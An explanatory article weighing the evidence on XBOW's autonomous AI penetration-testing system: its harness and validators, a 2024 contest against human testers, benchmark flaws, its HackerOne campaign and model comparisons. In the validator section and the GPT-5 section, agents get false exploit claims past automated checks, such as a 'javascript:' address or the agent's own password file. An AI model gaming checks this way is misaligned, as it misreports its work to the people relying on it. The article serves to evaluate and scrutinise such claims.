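# The XBOW blog and its evidence on autonomous AI hacking

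## The company, its blog and its 2024 contest with human testers

XBOW is a Seattle-based company that sells automated penetration tests. In a penetration test, or pentest, the owner of a computer system has someone try to break in, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Human specialists have traditionally done this by hand. XBOW uses software built around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and mostly tests web applications. Since July 2024 the company has kept a blog with its test results, accounts of vulnerabilities its system found, and comparisons of AI models. Researchers who study AI hacking cite these posts. In a June 2025 post, XBOW announced that its system had taken first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities.

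Oege de Moor founded XBOW in January 2024. He had been a professor at Oxford before founding Semmle, whose code-scanning product is now GitHub Advanced Security, and then GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, as de Moor (2024) recounts in *Introducing XBOW*. Three colleagues wrote many of the relevant posts. Nico Waisman, the chief information security officer, previously held the same job at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Albert Ziegler leads the AI work and writes most of the model tests. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt is an AI researcher and a professor at New York University.

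The blog is also the company's marketing, as the timing of its posts shows. On July 15, 2024, XBOW reported that its system solved 75% of a large set of public exercises. Two weeks later it repeated that figure when it announced a $20 million investment led by Sequoia Capital. The leaderboard post and the news of a $75 million round came out on the same day, according to XBOW's list of posts. In March 2026, XBOW (2026) announced a further $120 million at a valuation of over $1 billion. This doesn't make the results false, but XBOW decides which results to publish and has had a financial interest in how they look.

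The posts vary considerably in their value as evidence. Write-ups of single bugs are the easiest to check. They follow one vulnerability in one product, often with extracts from the agent's log (which XBOW calls a trace), and a reader can usually look up the public identifier and the vendor's fix. One such post covers CVE-2025-49493, a flaw in Akamai's CloudTest. Federico Kirschbaum, who heads the newer XBOW Security Lab, wrote a post of this type in November 2026 on 14 vulnerabilities in SAP software. Company news contains the broadest claims, including those about the contest with human testers. Posts on tests of new language models give numbers that outsiders cannot easily reproduce. Buyers' guides, such as "Bug Bounty Alternatives", explain why a customer might want an automated pentest and contain little new evidence. Of the 20 latest posts in XBOW's feed in mid-November 2026, nine were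 guides, six were product news, three dealt with vulnerabilities and two with models.

### How the system works

A customer gives XBOW a target and can also supply documents, login details or source code. According to XBOW, the software first maps the target's pages, the parameters they accept and the ways to log in. A coordinator then decides what to test and in what order, and assigns the work to agents, which are language models that can run commands and read the output. The software around the models, which engineers call a harness, gives them tools, divides the work and checks results.

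Each agent works briefly on one narrow aim. *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?* (Ciccone, 2026) gives XBOW's reasons. An agent that runs for a long time accumulates assumptions and gives too much weight to what it saw early on. Language models also tend to stop after one promising result. Agents running at the same time can repeat each other's work, so the coordinator has to track which parts of the target still need attention.

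XBOW reports an agent's apparent exploit only after a separate check, the validator, confirms it. An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability, as opposed to a suspicion that one exists.

Cross-site scripting is a good example of how a validator works. In this attack, a website delivers the attacker's script to another visitor, whose browser runs it as if it came from the site. An agent that claims to have found such a flaw must submit a web address as evidence. Ordinary code, with no AI in it, then opens the address in a browser to confirm that the injected script runs. It checks that a pop-up appears with the expected message and that the pop-up belongs to the target's own site.

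*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), the slides of a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes several checks on the same principle. For SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands through to the site's database, the agent must supply two requests, one telling the database to wait one second and the other five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response times. If the target's owner cooperates, XBOW can plant a long random string in a file or database that no outsider should be able to reach, and an agent that returns the string has broken in.

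Dolan-Gavitt gives a partly arithmetic reason for not simply letting a model judge the finding. If a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, then among a million people the test will flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 of the healthy, so a positive result is correct about 1% of the time. Vulnerabilities are also rare compared with the places where one might be, so a model that is merely good at recognising them will produce mostly false positives (reports of vulnerabilities that do not exist).

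Letting the model run commands does not solve this problem. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent made a quoting mistake in a command, read the password file on its own machine, and presented it as proof. He acknowledged that models may become able to check their own work, and cited Google's and OpenAI's 2025 mathematics olympiad results, which relied on self-verification.

Validators written as fixed code can also be fooled. XBOW's developers at first forgot to check what type of address an agent supplied, and an agent produced a pop-up with an address that began with "javascript:", which makes a browser run a script even if the site has no flaw. Another time, an agent took advantage of a browser protection the developers had switched off in the validator. Planted strings are more reliable because nobody can guess them, but retrieving one doesn't always prove a vulnerability, since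 some software for home storage devices lets users read any file on purpose.

Fixed code cannot detect business-logic flaws, which are mistakes in what an application allows, such as a shop accepting the same voucher twice. Recognising one requires an idea of what the application is for. Ciccone writes that XBOW compares these findings with a generated threat model, a description of what an attacker should not be able to do in that application. The company's claim of deterministic proof therefore covers most of its checks, but not all. On its current product page, XBOW limits the claim to "generally available" classes of vulnerability and labels the rest as previews. It also promises there that findings are "reviewed before you see them", but does not specify whether a person reviews them. The harness also uses language models to judge whether each agent action is safe before it is carried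 out.

### The contest of August 2024

The 75% in the launch post came from 543 exercises by PortSwigger, PentesterLab and other providers that train security professionals. The answers to such exercises might have been in a model's training data, so XBOW paid pentesting firms to write new exercises. *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024) explains that the firms received a list of vulnerability classes to cover and designed the rest themselves.

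The result was 104 small web applications in the form of capture the flag, a hacking exercise in which the attacker must retrieve a hidden string, so success is unambiguous. XBOW's system had already scored 85% on this set in the launch post. In August, *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024) added a comparison with human testers.

XBOW hired five testers from established firms and gave them 40 hours to solve as many of the challenges as they could. The most senior, Federico Muttis, had over 20 years of experience. XBOW's system attempted the same challenges without human help.

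| Party | Challenges solved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW's system | 85% | 28 minutes |
| Principal tester (Muttis) | 85% | 40-hour limit |
| Staff tester | 59% | 40-hour limit |
| Two senior testers and one junior | 59% or less each | 40-hour limit |
| All five testers pooled | 87.5% | 40-hour limit for each |

With 104 challenges, 85% must mean 88 solved and 87.5% means 91, so the four other testers together added only three challenges to the ones Muttis solved alone. XBOW's system beat everyone on the easy and medium challenges. Muttis came first on the hard ones and the system second, but *Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) reports only eight hard challenges in the public set, so a single challenge changes a score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

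This was a strong result for 2024. The challenges were new and unpublished, so the system could not have copied the answers, and a flag is either found or not, so the marking could not be generous. Muttis said he was shocked. But a challenge removes much of what makes a pentest hard. The tester knows that a flaw exists, gets a description of the application, has little to search, and knows from the flag when to stop. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) lists what the set leaves out: reconnaissance, agreeing on the scope, reporting, defences that react, and attacks that cross several machines. De Moor acknowledged that the experiment was controlled and named real web applications as the next step.

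Later accounts left out that caution. Ziegler (2026) wrote in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* that XBOW's agents had "matched a principal pentester's 40-hour assessment in 28 minutes". Muttis spent those hours on 104 separate puzzles, not on an assessment in the ordinary sense. He had about 23 minutes for each if he attempted them all, and some of his misses may simply reflect the time limit.

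The two times also measure different things. The 40 hours were a limit on one person's work, while XBOW almost certainly ran many challenges in parallel, since 28 minutes for 104 challenges comes to 16 seconds each. That speed matters to a customer waiting for results, but it does not show that the system was about 85 times as efficient as Muttis, and de Moor did not say what the run cost.

The contest had only one principal-level tester, who scored 26 points above the next most senior. With a gap that large, another principal tester could easily have turned the tie into a clear win or loss for XBOW. The system's own score may be just as unsteady. De Moor gave a single figure and did not say how many attempts it was based on. When Dhakal and colleagues ran one agent through the set twice with the same model, it solved 70 challenges each time, but 22 changed between solved and unsolved.

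Waisman wrote that XBOW meant the set as "a measurement and improvement baseline", so its engineers may have tuned the system on these challenges before the contest. Neither he nor de Moor said whether they had. De Moor's account suggests that the human testers had not seen the challenges before. The post's title claims more than the contest supports. The results support only the claim that XBOW's system could exploit common web flaws in small applications about as often as one very good tester under time pressure.

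### The challenges after publication

XBOW released the 104 challenges in September 2024 and invited others to use them. (The current version of the page gives the date as November 9, probably because someone read 9/11 with the day first.) Waisman asked AI developers not to train on the challenges. The files contain a canary string, a distinctive text that lets developers find the challenges in their training data and remove them.

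The first detailed academic run came from University College London. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) describe MAPTA, an open-source agent they built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and tested as a black box, without access to the applications' source code. It solved 80 of the 104 challenges (76.9%) at a total cost of $21.38. It solved only 57% of the cross-site scripting challenges and none of the three in blind SQL injection, where the attacker has to infer the database's answers from indirect signs such as delays. Its quickest solve took 26 seconds, which fits the view that XBOW's 28 minutes came from parallel runs. David and Gervais also complained that XBOW had described its method only in blog posts, so nobody could independently verify its 85% score.

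They also found defects in the set. Some descriptions hinted at the vulnerability, and 43 of the 104 applications needed repairs before they would run, because they depended on outdated software. A rival vendor, pwnkit, found in April 2026 that 39 would not build on a clean machine. According to pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026), 36 of these failed because the maintainers of Debian, a version of Linux, had moved an old package archive to a new address.

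The repairs are easy, but they make scores hard to compare. For example, the pwnkit agent's score on the XBOW benchmark could be advertised as 43%, 69% or 87.5%. It gets 43% if applications that fail to start count as failures and 69% if they are excluded. It gets 87.5% on a repaired copy if a challenge counts as solved when any of 74 runs, with varying settings, solved it.

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), from two universities in Turin and from Huawei, got a much lower result in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*. They solved 30 of the challenges by hand and then gave them to several agents. The best agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 19, and the researchers concluded that claims of near-human performance did not hold up. That conclusion goes too far, because their selection had a larger share of medium and hard challenges than the full set, and their agents had no browser.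 Without one, the agents failed every cross-site scripting challenge, even though the planning agent had recognised the flaw. XBOW's harness includes a browser. Their finding on business logic is harder to dismiss. The agents kept looking for standard technical errors and did not consider how the application was supposed to behave.

Dhakal and colleagues, whose company Kroda Labs works in security, asked how much of a score comes from the harness and how much from the model. They ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, with no special security tools. It averaged 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. MAPTA's security harness had reached 76.9% with GPT-5, so it added roughly ten points over the plain agent, while moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25. The GPT-5.5 runs had a larger budget, but GPT-5.5 still solved 89 challenges for under $0.75 each, the cap in the GPT-5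 runs. By July 2026, a general-purpose coding agent had scored higher on these challenges than the five human testers of 2024 had together.

The best scores on this set leave little room for improvement. Narisetty and Kore, of the vendor LaunchSafe, reported 104 out of 104 for their agent Mako. They built or improved about 50 of its tools during the campaign in response to its failures on these challenges, and allowed analysis of the source code between runs. This perfect score shows that Mako's tools fit the set, but it predicts little about how Mako would perform on an application it wasn't prepared for. Their paper's comparison with human scores is unfair to the humans, who had no such preparation.

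Newer models may also have learned the challenges in training. XBOW could guarantee that the challenges were new in August 2024, but it published the source code, flaws included, a month later. David and Gervais found no solutions online in 2025, and Bouchari and colleagues keep their own solutions off the public web. But XBOW itself had published a log of its system solving at least one of its new challenges, "Bad Captcha". Dhakal and colleagues planted a fresh random flag for every run, which stops a model from reciting a memorised flag but not from remembering where the flaw is. They suggest testing with unpublished challenges, or with altered copies that keep the same flaw. Until someone does so, nobody can say how much of the rise from 67% to 92% is due to memory rather than skill. XBOW now compares new models on a private set of challenges, which reduces the risk of memorised answers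 but means outsiders can no longer rerun the test.

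## First place on HackerOne in 2025

On June 24, 2025, XBOW announced that "the #1 hacker in the US is an AI", TechSpot reported. The company was now testing live websites instead of prepared challenges, and outsiders decided whether the flaws it reported were real. That made HackerOne a much more realistic test than the 2024 contest. But HackerOne ranks hackers by total points, which can come from many easy finds or a few hard ones.

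### How HackerOne awards points

In a bug bounty programme, an organisation invites outsiders to look for vulnerabilities in its systems and pays for valid reports. HackerOne hosts many such programmes, along with vulnerability disclosure programmes, which accept reports but generally pay nothing. In both cases someone has to check whether each report is real, new and within the programme's scope, a step security teams call triage.

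Hackers on HackerOne build up a score called reputation. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a hacker earns 7 points when a programme confirms a report, usually even if the programme pays no bounties. A hacker loses 5 points for a report with no real security problem and 10 for spam. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average payment. Eight confirmed reports to programmes that pay no bounties therefore earn 56 points, almost as many as the 57 for one report with a top bounty.

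HackerOne's country tables rank hackers by reputation and include only those who list that country in their profile, according to the company's *Announcing New Leaderboards*. TechSpot reported that XBOW's reputation was nearly 25% higher than that of its closest human competitor. That is a clear lead in points, but it doesn't show how difficult the vulnerabilities were to find.

### Choosing targets and reviewing findings

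XBOW had been trying its system on HackerOne since at least September 2024. In February 2025 the company was 11th in the US with 65 reports, 20 of them critical, according to a statement that HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins quoted in *Welcome, Hackbots*. By late June it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* explains how the company chose its targets. HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets, far more than a startup could afford to test. XBOW used language models and some manual work to extract the permitted domains from each programme's rules. It then searched for subdomains and scored every site, taking into account login forms, the number of reachable pages, the underlying technology, and any firewall in front of the site.

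Large companies often run several near-identical copies of a site for testing, and a flaw in one copy is likely to be in the others. XBOW grouped these copies by comparing their content and screenshots, so that its system could focus on distinct sites.

XBOW picked sites that looked promising and partly focused on particular types of vulnerability. This was sensible for a company that wanted results for its money, but it means the targets were not a random sample of the web. Nobody knows how many flaws the system missed on those sites, so we can't calculate a miss rate from the campaign.

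Reading the rules by machine also went wrong at least once, when a programme removed XBOW because its rules did not allow "automatic scanners". Such rules are fairly common. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 131 programmes out of 590 that barred automation, 259 that did not mention it, and only two that explicitly allowed it. These counts are approximate because pwnkit sorted the policies by keyword search.

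People took part before and after each attack. Staff helped interpret the rules and built the scoring system. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, De Moor said someone also had to give the system a web address and sometimes login details. After that it worked on its own. XBOW's security team reviewed each finding before sending it to HackerOne.

HackerOne required this review. The rules Prins announced in February 2025 said AI tools must not yet operate fully autonomously, and human experts had to confirm every potential vulnerability before submission. XBOW disclosed the review in the same post where it said its system "requires no human input". The two statements are compatible if "autonomous" covers only the work between choosing the target and receiving the finding, which is how XBOW uses the word.

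The review matters more when judging the system's accuracy. If the reviewers threw out many findings, the system was less reliable than its HackerOne record suggests. In a Hacker News thread about the post, one commenter asked how many findings the team had reviewed to get roughly 1,000 submissions. Dolan-Gavitt answered several other questions in the thread, but not that one. Another commenter objected that having a human check the report afterwards does not satisfy a ban on automated tools, because the ban covers the testing itself.

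### How many reports were valid

XBOW published a breakdown of its submissions, which is more than most vendors do. The meanings in this table follow HackerOne's *Report States*.

| Status in June 2025 | Meaning | XBOW's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The organisation has fixed the flaw | 130 |
| Triaged | The organisation has confirmed the flaw but not fixed it | 303 |
| New | Nobody has checked the report yet | 33 |
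| Pending | HackerOne has done a first check and the organisation has yet to decide | 125 |
| Duplicate | The organisation already knew of the issue | 208 |
| Informative | The information is valid but requires no action | 209 |
| Not applicable | The report contains no reproducible security problem | 36 |
| Total | | 1,044 |

The total is slightly below "nearly 1,060". The missing reports may have had a status that XBOW left out, such as "needs more info".

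Excluding those still marked new or pending, 886 reports had received a decision. Programmes had accepted 433 of these, or 49%, as valid and not previously reported. If duplicates count as real finds, the number rises to 641, or 72%.

The 49% figure is closer to the value that programmes got from the reports, because an organisation gains little from hearing about a flaw it already knows. It understates XBOW's skill, because a system that finds a real flaw a week after someone else has still found it. Some duplicates deserve less credit, though, because HackerOne also allows the duplicate label when one fix resolves several reports, which could all have come from XBOW.

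The informative reports are harder to classify. XBOW wrote that many described flaws excluded by the programme's rules, either because they were in other companies' software or because of their type, such as cache poisoning, in which an attacker gets a site to store a harmful or broken page and serve it to other visitors. These would be real vulnerabilities that the organisation had decided not to handle. Other informative reports may have described something harmless. If all the informative reports were real, only the 36 not-applicable reports were wrong, which is 4% of those with a decision. If none were real, 28% were wrong.

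XBOW says in the same post that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners", but its own figures show that programmes had confirmed fewer than half. The post also mentions "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", although XBOW had submitted only about 1,060. That total, which XBOW later used in its dispute with the International AI Safety Report, counts reports submitted, not those accepted.

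49% is still a good result by HackerOne's standards. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* cites HackerOne figures showing that about a quarter of 46,947 submissions in March 2026 were valid. The comparison is rough because HackerOne had received many poor AI-written reports by then, and XBOW's staff had filtered XBOW's submissions.

Acceptance also varied greatly between programmes. A Hacker News commenter found that Disney had accepted 22 of XBOW's 24 closed reports, but AT&T only 3 of 43. Dolan-Gavitt replied that many rejections were due to individual programmes' policies and to other researchers reporting the same flaw. Another commenter noted that AT&T had more exclusions in its rules. That is a plausible explanation, but it also suggests that XBOW did not follow those rules very closely when deciding what to submit.

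The severity figures have a similar problem. XBOW wrote that programme owners had classified the submissions of the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These total 885, about twice the number of accepted reports. If both counts cover the same reports, programmes had given severity labels to around 450 reports that they had not accepted by then. At most 158 of those could have been new or pending, so close to 300 must have been duplicates, informative or not applicable. The 54 is therefore not a reliable count of confirmed critical vulnerabilities.

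XBOW's report count may also exceed the number of distinct flaws it found, because one flaw can lead to a separate report for every company that runs the affected product. One of XBOW's best-known finds was a previously unknown cross-site scripting flaw in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that employees use to connect to their company's network. XBOW said the flaw affected over 2,000 hosts. It did not publish how many of its reports overlapped in this way.

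Individual finds don't have this problem. CVE-2025-49493, the flaw in Akamai's CloudTest, is an XML external entity vulnerability, in which an attacker sends an XML document that tells the server to load a file or address of the attacker's choosing. XBOW published a walkthrough of the discovery on June 30, 2025. This find is solid evidence that the system could find and exploit a new flaw in widely used commercial software.

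### Volume and difficulty

Practitioners mainly objected that XBOW had won with many fairly simple bugs. Prins told CyberScoop that such tools "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact, because business-logic flaws are very hard for an AI to find. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US federal government, looked at the badges on XBOW's profile and described the finds as mostly "surface material".

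XBOW's own numbers partly support them. Two thirds of the severity labels were medium or low, and the share of critical findings fell from 31% in the February statement (20 of 65) to 6% in the later 90-day figures, so the average report became less serious as the number of reports grew. Still, a third of the labels were high or critical, which is hard to reconcile with a record of trivial finds, even if some of those labels belonged to rejected reports.

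CyberScoop also reported a score of around 17 for XBOW. This must be the measure that *Signal & Impact*, by HackerOne, calls Impact, which is the average number of points per bounty on a scale from 0 to 50. A bounty somewhat below a programme's average earns 15 points and one above it earns 25, so 17 suggests that XBOW's paid findings were slightly less valuable than the typical paid finding. The score excludes unpaid programmes, which accounted for most of the 303 triaged reports.

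Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, gave the most useful explanation when he told CyberScoop that the bugs these tools find vary widely in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and to confirm with a program. This fits how XBOW works, since it reports only what its validators can confirm. Dolan-Gavitt's slides list the types of flaw that XBOW could check reliably on bug bounty sites, where it cannot plant a secret string in advance: cross-site scripting, cache poisoning, and open redirects, in which a link to a trusted site sends the visitor to another.

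Cross-site scripting (XSS) made up much of the record. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), by a former security researcher who is building a company in the same field, puts it at 90% of XBOW's score. That figure comes from a colleague who looked at the leaderboard's categories in 2025, and it is difficult to verify because most of XBOW's reports are hidden. Dolan-Gavitt's slides give XSS a share of about 52% in a separate scan of open-source software. On Hacker News, he agreed that there had been "a lot of XSS" and explained that it is a very common vulnerability.

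De Moor rejected the claim that the finds were superficial and promised examples of more complex ones. XBOW fulfilled that promise in July 2025 by publishing accounts of seven vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker run code on a server and another that the agent used to extract a file one byte at a time. The agent showed considerable persistence and technical skill, but all seven vulnerabilities belong to standard technical classes and none is a flaw in business logic. The accounts therefore address Koran's objection better than Prins's.

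XBOW's earnings were also low. De Moor acknowledged that its bounties had not covered the cost of running the system, which he called "quite compute intensive and not cheap". *Be skeptical of milestone announcements* puts XBOW's total earnings since February 2024 at less than $40,000. According to HackerOne's 2025 figures, bounty programmes on the platform paid out $81 million in total. Many of the programmes paid nothing, so low earnings don't prove that the bugs were unimportant, but they do show that XBOW's first place in reputation did not reflect a high income.

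One Hacker News commenter argued that ranking first does not make XBOW the best bug hunter in the country, because many programmes pay little and don't attract the best hackers. The commenter added that the internet is full of simple flaws that experts have no time or desire to look for, so a tool that finds them cheaply would be valuable. This seems right, but XBOW had not yet shown that it could find them cheaply.

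### From "0 to 10%" to "zero"

De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's false-positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of vulnerability, and that every bug sent to HackerOne had been validated. The 4% of reports that ended up as not applicable falls within his range, but that percentage comes after human review, so it doesn't measure how often the system itself was wrong.

A few weeks later the claim had become stronger. In the abstract of his Black Hat talk on August 7, 2025, Dolan-Gavitt promised agents that work "fully autonomously and with zero false positives". He was more careful in his slides, where he acknowledged "somewhat higher FPs" for several serious types of flaw on bug bounty sites. XBOW had to rely on rules of thumb for these, which included SQL injection and flaws that let an attacker run code on the server.

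They also explain why zero false positives is not a very informative target. A company can always lower its false-positive rate by missing more real flaws, and XBOW advertises only its false-positive rate. For example, to confirm that an attacker can read any file on a server, XBOW could ask the agent for one request that returns the password file. This catches more real flaws but lets more false ones through. XBOW could instead require a script that fetches any file by name, which is much harder to fake but excludes some real flaws for which the agent cannot write such a script.

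XBOW has kept using the slogan. The summary of its *200 Zero-Days, Zero False Positives* (2025) says "near-zero", despite the title. A sales paper, XBOW's *Autonomous Pentesting at Machine Speed, Without False Positives*, says that validation "eliminates" false positives. De Moor's range is the more credible description of the system in 2025, because it came from the person with the best access to the data and was less flattering than the marketing.

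In *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne's Prins singled out the validators as a possible solution to invented vulnerabilities, which were becoming a problem on the platform. HackerOne could see how programmes had judged the reports, so its praise counts for more than XBOW's own.

### The leaderboard since June 2025

In the same post, Prins announced that HackerOne would separate individuals from companies on the leaderboard. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* introduced the change soon afterwards. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW was a company with several employees and venture funding, "not just one person". He noted that many individual hackers also use AI, so its use was not the deciding factor. The separation was reasonable because a ranking of total points makes little sense when one competitor can buy more computing power to test more sites.

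XBOW then reached first place worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. Waisman (2025) announced this on August 18 in *XBOW on HackerOne*. He wrote that it had happened "right before BlackHat", which suggests late July or the first days of August. HackerOne appears to have split the leaderboard by then, and Waisman did not specify whether XBOW ranked first in a combined ranking or only among companies. He concluded that AI could "perform at the highest level of security research", but a reputation total cannot establish that, for the reasons the critics had already given. He also wrote that XBOW would stop trying to climb the leaderboard and focus on its customers.

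*Be skeptical of milestone announcements* reports that by early 2026, largely the same freelancers as before were back at the top. This is weak evidence that AI had fallen behind, because XBOW had stopped competing for first place and many of those freelancers use AI themselves.

By August 10, 2026, a rival company, Shinobi, had taken first place on HackerOne's business leaderboard with a very different set of vulnerabilities. Of the 161 it lists, 62 let a user reach other people's data by changing an identifier in a request, 17 were in business logic, and only six were cross-site scripting. Shinobi reports that programmes accepted more than 80% of its submissions and that the rest were duplicates. Its staff checked every finding by hand and submitted mainly the serious ones, which must have helped its acceptance rate.

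These figures come from the vendor itself, but they weaken the objection that AI can only find flaws with a fixed technical pattern. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, still considers AI less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business operates, as she told Zorz (2026) in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*. She also expects routine finds to earn less. HackerOne sells access to human hackers, so it benefits if they remain necessary, although Sprague declined to predict how long their advantage would last.

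HackerOne has changed a great deal since then. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, dates the surge in AI-driven reports to February 2026 and puts third-quarter volume 130% higher than a year earlier. In March 2026 the platform received more reports in an average day than XBOW had submitted in its campaign up to June 2025. HackerOne now uses AI agents to close clear-cut cases, and since May 2026 its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) have set separate conditions for companies.

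In late November 2026, XBOW's home page still advertised a system that "ranked #1 on HackerOne above every human researcher", without a date. It also gave a new total of more than 1,500 "reproducible exploits on production targets". XBOW did not say there how many of these a programme had accepted. HackerOne's 2025 figures include just over 560 valid reports from all autonomous agents, so the 1,500 probably include many duplicates and informative reports, or exploits that XBOW never submitted to HackerOne.

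## XBOW's tests of new language models

XBOW's system runs on language models from several other companies, and XBOW replaces them as better ones appear. So it tests each important new model, and often publishes results within a day of release. The results suggest very fast progress. GPT-5, from August 2025, missed 40% of the known vulnerabilities in XBOW's test, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, missed 10%.

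### The private test

XBOW now tests new models on real open-source applications in which it once found a vulnerability, instead of the 104 public challenges (Ziegler, 2026, *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals*). It keeps each application at the vulnerable version and checks whether its agents, running on the new model, can find and exploit the flaw again.

In the test XBOW described in May 2026, an agent gets 80 actions, each a script that can use ordinary commands or XBOW's own attack tools. The agent passes only if it produces a validated exploit. XBOW's main measure is the miss rate, the share of known vulnerabilities that a model fails to find.

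This is more realistic than a capture-the-flag exercise, but the choice of applications limits what a miss rate means, because XBOW has already found every flaw in the set. A miss rate of 10% means that the model missed one in ten of those flaws, not one in ten of all the flaws in a typical application. The set probably contains few or no flaws of the kinds that XBOW's earlier systems could not detect.

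As with the public challenges, newer models may have seen some answers in training. XBOW keeps the test private, but the applications are public, and maintainers often publish an advisory when they fix a vulnerability. Ziegler does not discuss possible training exposure in his posts on GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

When XBOW gave every model the same number of actions, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 found fewer vulnerabilities than older models. It took small steps, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, wrote long scripts that tried several things at once. Ziegler then gave the models equal numbers of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage, and Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6. He usefully published both results, which show that the unit of the budget can reverse a ranking.

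### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's tests had found GPT-5 about as good at capture-the-flag exercises as its predecessor, o3. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, did not dispute this but reported that GPT-5 did much better inside XBOW's harness. XBOW had run its system on live HackerOne targets at the Black Hat conference, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini together. A week later it repeated the run with GPT-5 and broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

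De Moor and Ziegler also wrote of gains of "more than a factor of two", but the size of the gain depends on the measure. In a single run, GPT-5 found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the older combination had found, while the older combination found only 23% of GPT-5's. If both percentages refer to the same set of shared vulnerabilities, GPT-5 found about three times as many in total. On XBOW's internal test, the pass rate rose from 55% to 79%, a factor of only 1.4.

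One of their explanations was that GPT-5 could write long, correct scripts that combined exploration with the next step of an attack. This is a real advantage, but a limit on the number of actions would exaggerate it, for the same reason that such a limit hurt Opus 4.7. GPT-5 was also good enough that XBOW's validator occasionally accepted cross-site scripting exploits that were not real.

A practitioner who blogs as strayvoltage was unconvinced. In *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025*, strayvoltage (2025) noted that one exploit XBOW had called a "master class" targeted perhaps the simplest possible flaw of its type. But strayvoltage also admitted not knowing what their own trial of the model had proved.

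The April 2026 results come from *GPT-5.5* (Ziegler, 2026). The table's last column gives the odds, which are hits divided by misses. Ziegler introduced this measure a few weeks later, in the Mythos study.

| Model | Found | Missed | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 82% | 18% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 10% | 9 |

GPT-5.5 found one and a half times as many vulnerabilities as GPT-5, missed a quarter as many, and had six times the odds of finding one. These figures all describe the same result. The number missed is relevant to a defender worried about what a test leaves behind. The share found is relevant for estimating how many of these applications an attacker could break into, and it makes the progress seem much smaller. The odds help to separate strong models, because a model that already finds 90% of the vulnerabilities has little room to increase its share.

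The odds are also very sensitive to chance at that level. Ziegler gave neither the number of applications nor error margins. If there were 100, sampling error would put GPT-5.5's share anywhere from about 84% to 96%, and its odds between 5 and 23. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 would still be far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 might not be. Comparing models on the same applications reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but we can't tell how much without the individual results.

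The April figures also don't fit the August ones. The August pass rate of 79% for GPT-5 means a miss rate of 21%, about half the 40% that Ziegler gave in April. XBOW may have made the test harder or changed the budget, but it did not explain the difference, so the two posts can't be combined into one trend. Ford (2026) later wrote in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that GPT-5.5 had cut misses by 75% compared with GPT-5 and by 44% compared with Opus 4.6. These reductions restate the April miss rates and don't come from a second test.

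Ziegler also compared black-box tests with white-box tests, in which the agent can read the source code. GPT-5.5 did better without the code than GPT-5 did with it. With the code, GPT-5.5 found so many of the flaws that Ziegler called the white-box benchmark "dead". The model also needed about half as many steps to log in to a site as the next best model, which saves time in real pentests.

### Mythos Preview

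Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model and invited XBOW to help assess it. Ten XBOW experts took part. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code.

If Opus 4.6 again missed 18%, a 42% cut would leave a miss rate of about 10%, the same as GPT-5.5's. Ziegler called Mythos Preview a significant step up over all existing models but acknowledged that its lead over GPT-5.5 was less pronounced. The lead was clearest when he gave each model the same number of tokens. Anthropic had said Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and the lead disappeared once Ziegler adjusted for estimated cost. He concluded that letting GPT-5.5 work longer was often the better choice.

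Ziegler also tested the agents without access to the source code or without access to the live site. Losing the live site reduced their performance more, even though every flaw in the set is visible in the code. The drop was even larger for other models than for Mythos Preview. Ziegler wrote that in many ways "live-site access matters more than source-code access", and that XBOW sells safe access to live sites for models.

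The scoring makes this result more likely, because a pass requires a working exploit. An agent without access to the site can't test its exploit, so it has no chance to correct a wrong address or a failed login. The experiment is good evidence that agents need a running application to build exploits, but it doesn't show whether they need one to notice a flaw, which is what a developer reviewing code would want to know.

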